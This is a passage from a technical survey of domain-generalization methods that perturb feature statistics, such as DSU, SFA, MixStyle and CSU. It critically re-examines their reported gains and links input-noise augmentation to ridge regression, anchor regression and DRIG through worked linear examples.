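| Digit-DG | 73.7 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 93% |
| PACS | 79.1 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 73% |
| VLCS | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 62% |

Even the small remainder may not come from the covariance. On all three benchmarks, Li and colleagues trained the main network at twice the learning rate for SFA-A as for SFA-S, so the two versions differ in more than their noise.

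In their ablation on Digit-DG, a fixed random offset alone reached 77.0% accuracy, and noise with the class covariance alone reached 77.3%. Adding random multiplication raised these to 79.2% and 79.3%. Using the class covariance instead of data-independent noise therefore improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Random multiplication alone, which also doesn't use the covariance, reached 78.3%, higher than either kind of additive noise alone.

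The accuracy of SFA-S also hardly depends on the amount of noise. On Digit-DG, the only benchmark where Li and colleagues varied it, every strength they tried from 0.01 to 1,000 gave between 78.2% and 79.2%, compared with 73.7% for ordinary training. Strength here is the variance of a random factor with mean 1, so at 1,000 the factor has a standard deviation of about 32 and nearly half of all activations change sign. Representations perturbed that heavily can't resemble those of any plausible domain, so the gain probably didn't come from simulating a shift.

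At 0.01 the factor typically differs from 1 by only a tenth, yet accuracy is 4.9 points above the baseline. Part of this gain may come from the loss function. On the digits, SFA adds three times the loss on perturbed representations to the loss on clean ones. As the noise shrinks, the two losses become equal and the total approaches four times the ordinary loss, which is much like raising the learning rate. Training with the second loss but no noise would show whether this explains part of the gain. Li and colleagues mention that a run without the SFA module brought no improvement, but they give neither its accuracy nor its exact loss.

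The SFA group may also have taken its digits baseline from earlier work, since it matches the one Zhou and colleagues reported for MixStyle to the decimal in all four domains. If the SFA group's own training code does better than that without any noise, the table overstates what noise adds. The comparison between SFA-S and SFA-A wouldn't change.

Accuracy on Digit-DG may improve with almost any regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The digit classifier is a small network trained from random weights without standard image augmentation, while the PACS and VLCS classifiers have both pretraining and augmentation. Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. DropBlock, a general-purpose regularizer that blanks out patches of the representation, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the digits and lowered it by 0.3 on PACS.

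### How both results could hold

On PACS, fixed noise of size 1 lowers accuracy by 2.1 points when it replaces DSU's scaled noise and raises it by 1.9 points in SFA-S. These results are compatible because a size of 1 means something different in each method. The explanations below are inferences from the formulas and settings, since neither the DSU nor the SFA paper reports an experiment that swaps these features between the methods.

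When DSU raises a channel's mean by 1, it raises the value at every position by 1, so the shift remains after the network averages over positions. SFA-S instead draws separate noise for each entry. At the end of a ResNet-18, each channel has 49 positions, and the average of 49 independent draws has a standard deviation 1/7 that of a single draw. If SFA acts before that averaging, as its formulas imply, most of its noise cancels.

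Fixed noise can also invert a channel, turning its highest values into its lowest. This happens when the noise makes the new standard deviation negative. In the earlier example, image 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so adding Gaussian noise with a spread of 1 would invert the channel about 31% of the time. With DSU's own spread of 0.1118, this would happen about four times in a million. SFA-S reverses the sign of individual entries, but not of a whole channel at once.

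DSU also applies noise at six points, so noise of the wrong size builds up through the network, while SFA applies it once, near the end. SFA always trains on a clean copy of each example as well, and then scales the final representation to a length of one. Both limit how much harm large noise can do. DSU has no clean copy, and badly sized noise reaches almost every training step, so matching the spread should matter much more for DSU.

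An earlier experiment compared several kinds of noise in a single set-up. In *Normalization Perturbation*, Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022) trained an object detector on Cityscapes and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to Cityscapes scenes. Independent noise on each activation, as in SFA, raised mean average precision from 22.0 to 25.3. Their own method, which multiplies the channel statistics by random factors, raised it to 44.0. Neither kind of noise used the training spread, so nearly all of the difference came from perturbing channel statistics instead of individual activations.

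Fan and colleagues then made the second kind depend on how much each channel's mean varied across the batch. By itself, this change gave a slightly worse result, 43.2. When they also altered the colours and sharpness of the training images, it did slightly better than the version that ignores the spread, 46.3 against 45.2. They attribute this to the original images differing little in style, which makes their spread a poor guide to which channels carry style until the alterations add variety.

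This tests less than it seems to. For a channel with values x and mean μ, the adjusted method computes

y = αx + δ(β − α)μ

where α and β are the random factors and δ is the channel's variance divided by that of the most variable channel. If a channel's mean never varies, δ is 0 and y = αx, so the method still multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by α. The training spread controls only part of the noise, and even a perfect guide to future shifts could have made only a limited difference.

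### Batch sizes, baselines and chance

Changing the batch size alone can alter accuracy on PACS by as much as DSU does. In Li and colleagues' tests, ordinary training without added noise scored 81.0% with 16 images per batch and 75.6% with 256. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the 5.1 points DSU adds at the standard batch size of 64. With batches of 16, ordinary training beats the shared-scale version and comes within 0.2 points of the best fixed noise, although both of those used batches of 64.

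DSU still beat ordinary training at every batch size, by 3.9 to 5.1 points, so a badly chosen batch size can't explain the whole gain. The gain was largest at the batch size Li and colleagues used for their main results. With each method at its best batch size, DSU reaches 84.9% and ordinary training 81.0%. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the scaling, because the ablations cover only one batch size.

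The same test suggests that a precise estimate of the spread isn't important. An estimate from 16 images typically has about twice the error of one from 64, yet DSU scored highest with 16.

Neither the DSU nor the SFA results have error bars, and the 2023 follow-up repeats DSU's ablations without them. Zhou and colleagues, using the same network and dataset, report 77.0 ± 0.6 on art paintings and 69.2 ± 0.6 on sketches for an ordinary ResNet-18. If DSU and SFA vary about as much from run to run, and the four styles vary independently, the difference between two four-style averages would typically vary by about 0.4 points. DSU's lead of 2.9 points over the best fixed noise would be far outside that range, but SFA-A's lead of 0.7 points over SFA-S on PACS could well be chance.

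Zhou and colleagues' baseline is also stronger than DSU's. The DSU experiments follow the MixStyle set-up, but their ordinary training scored 74.3% on art paintings, 2.7 points lower than in the original MixStyle experiments. DSU's average gain would be 4.6 points if measured against the original baseline's average of 79.5%.

Some methods vary much more. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) reports standard deviations across random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, for ResNet-18 on PACS. GroupDRO, which trains for the worst-off group, has a standard deviation of 1.85 points, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images, has one of 5.52. The paper highlights these two because its own method reduced their variation the most, so they are not typical. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization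 with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training on PACS averages 83.8 ± 0.8 under DomainBed, a shared test suite from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and one rival method has a range of ± 3.2 on sketches. A single run of such a method could easily reverse a ranking based on one or two points.

### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies with repeated runs confirm that perturbing feature statistics can help, but the scaled versions have only a small lead, if any. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) tested such methods on aerial images, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, shared optimizer settings and five random seeds. The methods included MixStyle and EFDMix, which blends the whole distribution of a channel's values instead of just the mean and standard deviation. They also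 included CSU, a relative of DSU with correlated noise, but not DSU itself. The network was trained on two image collections and tested on identifying objects such as buildings, cars and ships in a third. The scores are mean average precision, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Tested on | ERM | MixStyle | EFDMix | CSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 72.0 ± 1.2 | 78.7 ± 1.2 | 78.2 ± 4.3 | 76.1 ± 1.5 |
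| AID | 77.5 ± 2.1 | 76.8 ± 1.6 | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 1.0 |
| DFC15 | 50.1 ± 6.2 | 53.2 ± 4.0 | 51.9 ± 3.8 | 56.3 ± 2.6 |
| Average | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 70.2 |

MixStyle's gain of 6.7 points on UCM is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On AID, all the methods gain almost nothing. Almouradi and Aptoula attribute this to AID's mix of images from many sensors and resolutions, which makes its styles overlap more with the training data. CSU's gain of 6.2 points on DFC15 is only about twice its standard error, because the results of ordinary training varied a lot between seeds.

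CSU, the only one of the three that measures the training spread, scores 0.7 points higher than MixStyle on average but lower on UCM. All three score far below a network trained on the target collection, which averages 95.4. Almouradi and Aptoula attribute part of this gap to differences in resolution, sensors and the mix of objects, which changes to channel statistics can't correct. They were comparing these methods with their own, so they had little reason to make them look good.

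*ConStyX* (2025) compared DSU with other methods on medical images, where the network has to outline structures in scans from unseen sources. DSU, CSU, MixStyle and two other methods that change feature statistics gave similar results, as did a method that passes images through random convolutions, whose noise does not depend on the training spread. The paper, which also proposes a competing method, attributes this to all six methods changing only an image's style and so covering a narrow range of unseen domains. If scaling to the training spread were the main source of accuracy, DSU and CSU should have been more accurate than the other four.

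These comparisons mostly use convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, and stronger pretraining leaves much less to gain on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fits a linear classifier to representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. With ordinary training on three styles, this classifier averages 94.98% accuracy on the fourth. A perfect classifier could add only about 5.0 points, slightly less than DSU added to a ResNet-18. CLIP's training data also probably included a great many drawings and cartoons, so sketches no longer differ much from what it was trained on. Because the CLIP network stays fixed in this set-up, adding noise inside it could change only the final classifier, while DSU was meant to change how the earlier layers learn.

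## How far beyond the observed range do the perturbations reach?

A network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons needs little preparation for a new style that lies between them, but more for one that lies outside them all. It therefore matters how far the added noise moves a channel's statistics past those of the training images, and which properties of an image the noise can change at all.

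### Interpolation and extrapolation

MixStyle interpolates, so its blends always lie between the statistics of two training images. At the recommended α of 0.1, blending also reduces the standard deviation of the means by about 4%.

DSU can *extrapolate*, or produce values outside the observed range. Li and colleagues credit this to the Gaussian distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. In the four-image batch from earlier, the means range from 0.8 to 1.4. Image 2's mean is 1.4, so any positive draw pushes it outside that range. Image 1's mean is 1.0, and about 22% of draws push it outside. Across all four images, the figure is about 36%. A batch of 64 images covers a wider range, and if their means follow a bell curve, the figure falls to roughly 10%.

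Perturbed values land outside the observed range mainly because DSU centres its noise on each image, including those at the edge, and not because the Gaussian has no limit. Noise drawn evenly from within one spread would also push image 2 above 1.4 half the time. The Gaussian's tails affect only how far outside a value can land, and a draw beyond three spreads comes up about once in 370. Overall, the noise adds a variance of s² to the s² already present, so the extrapolation is real but modest, with the perturbed means having a spread √2 times the original, or 41% wider.

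In *Cross-Domain Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024) used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of vectors, to measure how far each method moves the representations. On PACS, the distance was 0.031 for MixStyle and 0.070 for DSU.

Perturbing further beyond the observed range doesn't reliably help. In person re-identification, a network must find the same person in pictures from different cameras. Li and colleagues trained on one set of such pictures, Market1501, and tested on another, DukeMTMC. DSU, which perturbs further than MixStyle, scored a mean average precision of 32.0, and MixStyle scored 28.2. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison in MixStyle's original code, MixStyle scored 23.8 and DSU 21.2.

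Some new domains also lie well outside the range of either method. Park, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *Test-Time Style Shifting* that neither MixStyle nor DSU can cover a style far from the source domains, such as sketches. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of PACS feature statistics, which can distort distances. In *SETA*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2024) report distances in a network's last layer. Sketches were on average 15.9 units from the source domains, while the other three styles were 7.0 to 9.2 units from theirs. Yet DSU gained almost 9 points on sketches, so noise can apparently help with a style it doesn't reach.

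### Long noise vectors and large shifts

With many channels, random noise can be large overall and still have almost no component in the direction of a particular shift. The last group of layers in a ResNet-18 has 512 channels. If we measure each channel's mean in units of its own spread and draw the noise independently for each channel, as DSU does, the noise is a vector ε of 512 standard Gaussian draws. Its expected squared length is 512, so its length is about √512 ≈ 22.6.

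Now suppose a new domain shifts the representation along a direction u, a vector of length 1. The part of the noise that lies along u is

u · ε = Σ uᵢ εᵢ, with variance Σ uᵢ² = 1

The noise is typically about 1 unit along any direction chosen in advance, however many channels there are. The other 99.8% of its squared length is perpendicular to that direction.

If the shift is 5 units, a draw exceeds it along u about three times in ten million. Training on 8,000 images 50 times each gives 400,000 draws at this layer, even if the noise is always on. The chance that at least one of them exceeds the shift is about one in nine.

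A shift of 5 units needn't look unusual in any one channel. Divided evenly among 512 channels, it moves each by only 0.22 of that channel's spread. But the channels move up or down in one particular pattern, and a later layer that adds them up in that pattern gets a signal of 5 from the shift. It usually gets only about 1 from random noise, because independent draws mostly cancel out. Random noise therefore rarely resembles a large shift that moves many channels together, as a change of drawing style would.

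Training with noise may still offer some protection against larger shifts. As the one-channel example showed, noise penalizes large weights, and halving a linear layer's weight on a pattern halves its response to a shift of any size along that pattern. A deep network is not linear, so good behaviour under a shift of 1 unit doesn't guarantee good behaviour under a shift of 5.

### Reaching further

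One remedy is to correlate the noise across channels. Suppose every pair of the 512 channels has a correlation of just 0.1. In the direction where all the channels rise together, the training images have a variance of 1 + 511 × 0.1 = 52.1, or a standard deviation of 7.2. A shift of 5 units in that direction is common among the training images, but DSU almost never produces one because its noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

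Correlated style uncertainty (CSU), Zhang and colleagues' method, gives its noise the covariance of the batch. In this example, the noise would exceed 5 units on about 24% of draws at full strength. CSU's random multiplier lowers this share to about 11% at the setting for PACS. CSU reaches 11% even though the multiplier makes its typical perturbation only about two thirds as large as DSU's.

CSU averaged 85.2% on PACS, against 84.1% for DSU. It beat DSU by 1.4 points on art paintings and on cartoons, but by only 0.8 on sketches, the most distant style. This fits the idea that the direction of the noise matters more than its size, though the evidence is weak. The DSU scores are identical to those Li and colleagues published, so Zhang and colleagues probably didn't rerun DSU. They also used a different α for CSU on each dataset.

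The computation needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of channels, but Zhang and colleagues found the extra time negligible for networks of this size. Limited coverage is a more serious drawback. With 64 images per batch, at least 449 of the 512 directions get no noise, so CSU reaches further than DSU only along directions in which the training images already vary.

The same is true of a simpler approach in *Decentralized Domain Generalization with Style Sharing* (2025), which is designed for devices that train together without a central server. It moves the statistics of some images farther from the batch average. If a step doubled the distance, image 2's mean would go from 1.4 to 1.7. In the 512-channel case, a typical image lies about 22.6 units from the average, so doubling its distance produces a coherent shift of that size. But the shift always follows a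 direction in which some training image already differs from the rest.

Another remedy is to multiply the noise. Independent noise must be multiplied by 5 to reach 5 units along u as often as it now reaches 1. This enlarges the noise in all 512 directions to extend its reach in one. The noise vector grows to a length of about 113, and every channel typically moves by five of its own spreads. For linear models, anchor regression links such a multiplier to the size of shift that a guarantee covers, but for deep networks people set it by trial and error.

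*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* reports such a trial, using a ResNet-18 on PACS. Of the variance multipliers tested (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20), 1 helped only marginally and the best was 10, which makes the standard deviation about 3.2 times as large. The experiments used 20 for the larger ResNet-50 and 5 for training on a single source domain, so no one value suits every case. The low single-domain value is awkward, because a developer with only one domain presumably needs perturbations that reach further. These numbers also don't transfer to DSU, because the paper's method measures spread across the channels of a layer, not across images, and leaves the fine detail in the representation alone, which probably lets it tolerate more noise.

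The noise can also be chosen to raise the model's loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the 512 scaled statistics, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For small steps, random noise changes the loss by g · ε, which is typically about the length of g. A step of 1 unit along g changes the loss by the same amount as random noise 22.6 units long.

*Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (2025) applies a version of this idea to source domains that cannot pool their data. The method treats the mean and standard deviation as adjustable values and uses classifiers from the other domains to steer them towards styles outside all of the source domains. Earlier methods for this setting blended statistics shared between domains, so every new style fell between existing ones.

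Finding the worst direction takes at least one extra forward and backward pass through the later layers for each batch, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues chose not to use such attacks. The worst direction for the current model may also be one that no real shift will take.

Park and colleagues adjust the test image, so the training perturbations do not have to reach its style. If the image's statistics are too far from those of the source domains, their method replaces them with the average statistics of the nearest domain. This is a blunter form of the correction in DSU++. It works for a style at any distance, but it discards any information about the image's class that the original statistics contained.

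### When larger noise makes the label wrong

Every remedy that extends the noise risks changing what the training example shows. In the earlier case of dogs and guitars, noise scaled to the dogs' own spread almost never moves a typical dog past the midpoint between the classes, but with a multiplier of 3.2 it does so about one time in ten.

Noise chosen to increase the loss reaches the midpoint between classes sooner, because the loss for a dog usually rises fastest toward another class. The midpoint is 2 units away in this example, so any longer step in that direction produces a wrong label. Volpi and colleagues penalize distance for this reason, but the right limit depends on the true distance between the classes, which the network is still learning.

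Large noise can also destroy information without turning one class into another. With its noise multiplied by 3.2, DSU would invert image 1's channel about 8% of the time. The result may not look like anything recognizable, in which case no label would be right.

Style changes can also be harmful. The tests in *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* suggest that very large multipliers make a network rely on shape alone, although texture also helps to identify objects. For example, a zebra and a horse have similar outlines, so if the noise flattens the channels that respond to stripes, the network is trained to output "zebra" for features indistinguishable from a horse's.

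### What channel statistics can change

Even very large noise can make only certain kinds of change. According to Li and colleagues, feature statistics capture characteristics such as colour, texture and contrast. Changing the means and standard deviations in early layers can't turn a dog's head, hide its legs behind a fence or show it from above. In later layers, where a channel might respond to ears, raising the mean could strengthen the ear features, but the noise still can't rearrange the dog's parts.

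This may matter more for newer designs such as vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They tend to depend less on texture than convolutional networks do, so a method that works by making texture unreliable should help them less.

Guo and colleagues tested this on two token-based networks, the transformer Swin-T and GFNet-H-Ti, which uses filters to mix information between tokens. Their own method, SETA, changes the spatial arrangement instead of the statistics. It selects the tokens of an image that contain the most edges, then mixes them with shuffled tokens from another image. The shuffled tokens keep their local texture but no longer form an object, so the network has to recognize the first image by its overall shape. The scores are average accuracies over five datasets, with three runs on each.

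| Method | Swin-T (%) | GFNet-H-Ti (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.92 | 66.59 |
| MixStyle | 65.93 | 66.70 |
| DSU | 67.29 | 67.33 |
| SETA | 67.50 | 68.21 |
| SETA with DSU | 67.81 | 68.36 |

DSU raised Swin-T's accuracy by 0.37 points, about one and a half standard errors, so the gain could be chance. On PACS alone the gain was 0.7 points, far less than the 5.1 points DSU added to a ResNet-18, although the training set-ups differ. MixStyle lowered Swin-T's accuracy, almost entirely because of a drop from 45.2% to 40.6% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles.

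SETA did better, but its advantage over DSU is clear only on GFNet-H-Ti. Guo and colleagues attribute this advantage to a stronger reliance on shape, but their measurements support that only weakly. They estimate that 31.2% of the dimensions in the ordinary GFNet-H-Ti encode shape, rising to 33.4% with DSU and 33.8% with SETA. DSU achieved most of the increase without changing the spatial arrangement. Mixing whole images, without selecting edges or shuffling, produced 44% of SETA's gain in accuracy.

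### Separating class from domain

Liu and colleagues' XDomainMix tries to separate features that identify the class from features that identify the domain, whereas DSU and MixStyle perturb both without distinguishing them. XDomainMix gives each number in the representation a class score and a domain score. The class score is the number's value multiplied by the gradient of the classifier's output for the correct class, which estimates how much the number contributed to that output. The domain score is the same calculation with a second classifier, trained to tell the source domains apart.

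The method counts the half of the numbers with the highest class scores as class-related. The share it counts as domain-related repeatedly rises from 10% to 50%. It perturbs only the domain-related numbers. It blends those that also relate to the class, such as those for the texture of a painted dog's fur, with the corresponding part of another dog from a different domain. It blends those that relate only to the domain, such as those for a painted background, with an image of another class. In one case out of five, it removes the numbers that relate to both class and domain.

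Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets that cover quite different shifts. Accuracy for FMoW is for the worst-performing group.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM (%) | MixStyle (%) | DSU (%) | XDomainMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Artistic style | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style | 43.8 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Hospital | 70.3 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 80.9 |
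| FMoW (satellite images) | Region | 32.3 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.9 |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals) | Camera location | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 48.2 |

On TerraIncognita, DSU moved the representations more than three times as far as MixStyle (0.109 against 0.032) and lost 4.6 points compared with ordinary training. A new camera location brings a new background and viewpoint, and changes in colour and contrast imitate these poorly. XDomainMix moved the representations even further (0.144) but gained 2.1 points, so distance alone evidently doesn't determine the result.

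The losses are less certain than they look, because Liu and colleagues ran DSU themselves but took the ERM scores from earlier papers. For DomainNet, Guo and colleagues list an ERM score of 40.9% with the same type of network, and DSU would have gained 1.7 points over that baseline. DSU also did not lower the score on TerraIncognita when Guo and colleagues tested it with token-based networks.

XDomainMix's clearest gain is on Camelyon17, where it added 10.6 points over ten runs, 9.3 of them from blending alone. On FMoW, blending both domain-related parts scored 31.9%, slightly below ordinary training, and accuracy rose to 35.9% only when the method also removed some features. The FMoW gain seems to come from training the network to work without certain information rather than from showing it a wider range of examples.

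XDomainMix needs at least two labelled source domains, since its second classifier has to learn what distinguishes them. It also doesn't change whatever the source domains have in common. If the dogs stand on grass in both photographs and paintings, grass doesn't help identify the domain, so the method will tend to preserve it.

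## For which shifts is there a guarantee?

No one can yet calculate from DSU's formulas how well a ResNet-18 will do on an unseen style. But for a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, one can write down exactly which test distributions a training method's worst-case guarantee covers. These distributions are the method's robustness set. The robustness set for adding noise to the inputs differs from the set for using differences between training environments, mainly in whether the label changes when the inputs do.

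### Noise as a ridge penalty

Let X be the vector of inputs, Y the number to predict and b the vector of coefficients, so that the prediction is Xᵀb, the sum of each input times its coefficient. Assume that every variable averages zero in training, which removes the need for a constant term. The augmentation adds independent noise ξ_k with mean zero to each input and leaves Y unchanged. As in the one-channel calculation for DSU, the cross terms average zero, so the expected squared error is

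E[(Y − (X + ξ)ᵀb)²] = E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] + Σ E[ξ_k²] b_k²

The penalty is now each input's noise variance times its squared coefficient, summed over the inputs. If all inputs get the same amount of noise, the result is *ridge regression*, a standard method for keeping coefficients small. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this equivalence as well known. The equivalence is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, a simple classifier.

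With spread-scaled noise, input k gets noise of variance s²v_k, where v_k is the input's variance in the training data and s is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the input's. The penalty is s² Σ v_k b_k². Dividing each input by its standard deviation changes its coefficient to c_k = √v_k · b_k and the penalty to s² Σ c_k². Training with spread-scaled noise is therefore ridge regression on standardized inputs.

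Noise can also be correlated across inputs, as in CSU. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) derives a general penalty for augmentation in linear models, which depends on the covariance of the changes the augmentation makes. For noise with covariance Σ, the penalty is bᵀΣb, where b is the vector of coefficients. If Σ is s² times the full covariance of the inputs, the penalty is s² times the variance of the model's predictions, and the best coefficients are the least-squares ones divided by 1 + s². Every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so at least in a linear model, noise that copies the covariance of the training data doesn't make the model rely less on fragile inputs relative to stable ones.

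*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee for the penalty when the test data has measurement errors that the training data lacked. If those errors are independent of everything else and their variance stays below a limit, the penalized loss equals the worst-case error. Noise augmentation is therefore suited to errors from a worn thermometer, but not to data from a colder country, where the temperature really is lower and everything that depends on it changes too.

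### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced, is designed for shifts of the second kind. It needs an *anchor*, A, which records the environment each example came from, such as a hospital, a year or a laboratory batch. The anchor may influence the other variables, but they must not influence it. The training data follow the equation

(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + M A

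Here H stands for hidden variables, the matrix B contains the effects of the variables on one another, and ε is random noise. The matrix M determines how much the anchor shifts each variable. When the model is in use, B and the distribution of ε stay the same, but a new shift v replaces MA.

The method splits the prediction error, Y − Xᵀb, into two parts. P_A(Y − Xᵀb) is the part that the anchor predicts. If the anchor is a set of environment labels, this is simply the average error in each environment. (Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb) is whatever remains. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

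E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ penalizes predictions more heavily for being too high or too low on average across an environment.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for every b, this loss is equal to

sup E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] over all v in C^γ, where C^γ = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}

Here "sup" means the largest value, and E_v is the average under the shift v. E[AAᵀ] measures how much the anchor varied in training, so M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ is the covariance of the shifts that the training environments caused in the variables. The symbol ⪯ means that the squared shift doesn't exceed γ times this observed variance in any direction. The penalized loss on the training data equals the worst-case error over all shifts in the directions in which the environments differed, up to a limit set by γ. Because γ multiplies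 squares, γ = 5 covers shifts up to √5 (about 2.24) times the typical size seen in training. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts in directions in which the environments never differed.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) describes the robustness set as amplifications of the heterogeneity observed in the data. This is an exact form of the assumption behind spread-scaled noise, that the direction of the shift comes from the data and the user chooses its size. But anchor regression doesn't assume that the label stays the same, since v can shift Y and H as well as X.

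### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example that has a single input. X could be the activity of one gene, Y the activity of another, and H that of a third, unobserved gene that regulates both. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and marks which of two experimental batches a sample comes from.

X = A + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But X also tends to be high when H is high, and H raises Y further, so a larger coefficient predicts better in training. X has a variance of 3 and a covariance of 5 with Y, so the least-squares coefficient is 5/3, or about 1.67.

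For anchor regression, write out the prediction error:

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y

Only the first term depends on the anchor, so the loss is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + γ) + 1. The loss is smallest at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). This value of b is 5/3 for γ = 1 and 9/7 (about 1.29) for γ = 5, and it approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

Suppose a new batch shifts X by a fixed amount t instead of by ±1. The expected squared error becomes (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1. This is the anchor loss with t² in place of γ, as the theorem implies, so we can compute the error under this shift from the training data alone, even though the shift never occurred in them.

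| Method | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, t² = 5 | Error, t² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

No coefficient has a lower worst-case error than anchor regression with γ = 5 when the squared shift, t², is at most 5. Anchor regression has a lower error than least squares once t² exceeds 2.2, and a lower error than the causal coefficient until t² reaches 12. The causal coefficient protects against a shift in X of any size, but it has the largest error of the three when there is no shift.

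Even that safety applies only to shifts in X. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H, which changes the relation between X and Y. The causal coefficient then did worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift size they tried.

### The same example with noise on X

Now train on the same two batches, but add noise to X and leave Y as it is. The standard deviation of X is √3, so noise of s spreads has a variance of 3s². The variance of X rises to 3(1 + s²), while its covariance with Y stays at 5. The best coefficient is therefore

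b = 5 / (3(1 + s²))

With noise of half a spread, the coefficient is 1.33. It falls to the causal value of 1 at about 0.82 spreads, then to 0.83 at one spread and 0.33 at two. At one spread, the typical size in DSU, the errors for the three shifts in the table would be 5.72, 5.86 and 6.42, each larger than the error with the causal coefficient.

Noise of half a spread does quite well, with errors of 3.89, 4.44 and 6.67, but only by luck. Noise always shrinks the coefficient towards 0, and in this example the causal value happens to lie between 0 and the least-squares coefficient. Suppose that H lowers Y instead of raising it, so that Y = X − 2H + ε_Y. The least-squares coefficient is now 0.33, below the causal value of 1. Anchor regression with γ = 5 raises it to 0.71, while noise of one spread lowers it to 0.17. At a squared shift of 25, the error is 14.33 for least squares, 6.06 for anchor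 regression and 20.42 with the noise, so the augmentation has made the model less robust to the shift that separated the two training batches.

Adding noise to X while holding Y fixed goes wrong because a real shift in X also moves Y. In the original example, anchor regression with γ = 5 gives the same coefficient as stretching A by √5. The stretch raises the variance of X from 3 to 7. Because Y depends on X, it also raises the covariance of X and Y from 5 to 9, so the coefficient is 9/7. If we instead add noise with a variance of 4 to X and hold Y fixed, the variance still rises to 7 but the covariance stays at 5. The coefficient is then 5/7, or about 0.71.

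### When label-preserving noise is enough

There is a case in which the two methods agree. The anchor loss can also be written as

E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] + (γ − 1) E[(P_A Y − (P_A X)ᵀb)²]

If the average label is the same in every environment, P_A Y is zero and the second term becomes (γ − 1) bᵀΣ_A b, where Σ_A is the covariance of the environments' average inputs. This equals the penalty from adding noise with covariance (γ − 1)Σ_A to the inputs. So in a linear model, input noise that leaves the label unchanged has the guarantee of Theorem 1 if the environments have the same average label and the noise follows the differences between their average inputs.

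Image styles meet the first condition if the mix of classes is the same in every style. The genes in the example don't meet it, because the average of Y is +1 in one batch and −1 in the other.

DSU doesn't meet the second condition, because it scales its noise to the total spread. In the example, X has a total variance of 3, of which only 1 comes from the batches. The rest comes from H and ε_X, which vary as much within each batch. With a single input, this affects only the amount of noise, but with many inputs it also affects its direction, because the total spread includes the differences between classes. This fits MixStyle's results on PACS, where blending between styles helped much more than blending within a style.

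Using only the variation between environments would also limit the directions that the augmentation can cover. PACS has three source styles, and their three averages can differ in at most two directions, even in a layer with 512 channels.

### Shifts in variance

Environments with the same means can still differ in variance, for instance if one hospital treats a much wider range of patients than another. Anchor regression doesn't use this information, because it depends only on means. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) proposes Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), which uses differences in both mean and variance.

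DRIG treats the environment with the least variation as a reference, numbered 0. Let R_e(b) be the expected squared error in environment e, and let ω_e be weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimizes

R_0(b) + γ Σ ω_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b))

With γ = 0, this is least squares on the reference environment alone, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on all the data pooled together. The robustness set consists of all shifts v that satisfy

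E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ ω_e (S_e − S_0)

Here v replaces all the random input to the equations, including the ordinary noise. S_e is the average in environment e of that input times its own transpose, so it includes the variance as well as the squared mean. In anchor regression, γ multiplies only the part that comes from the means.

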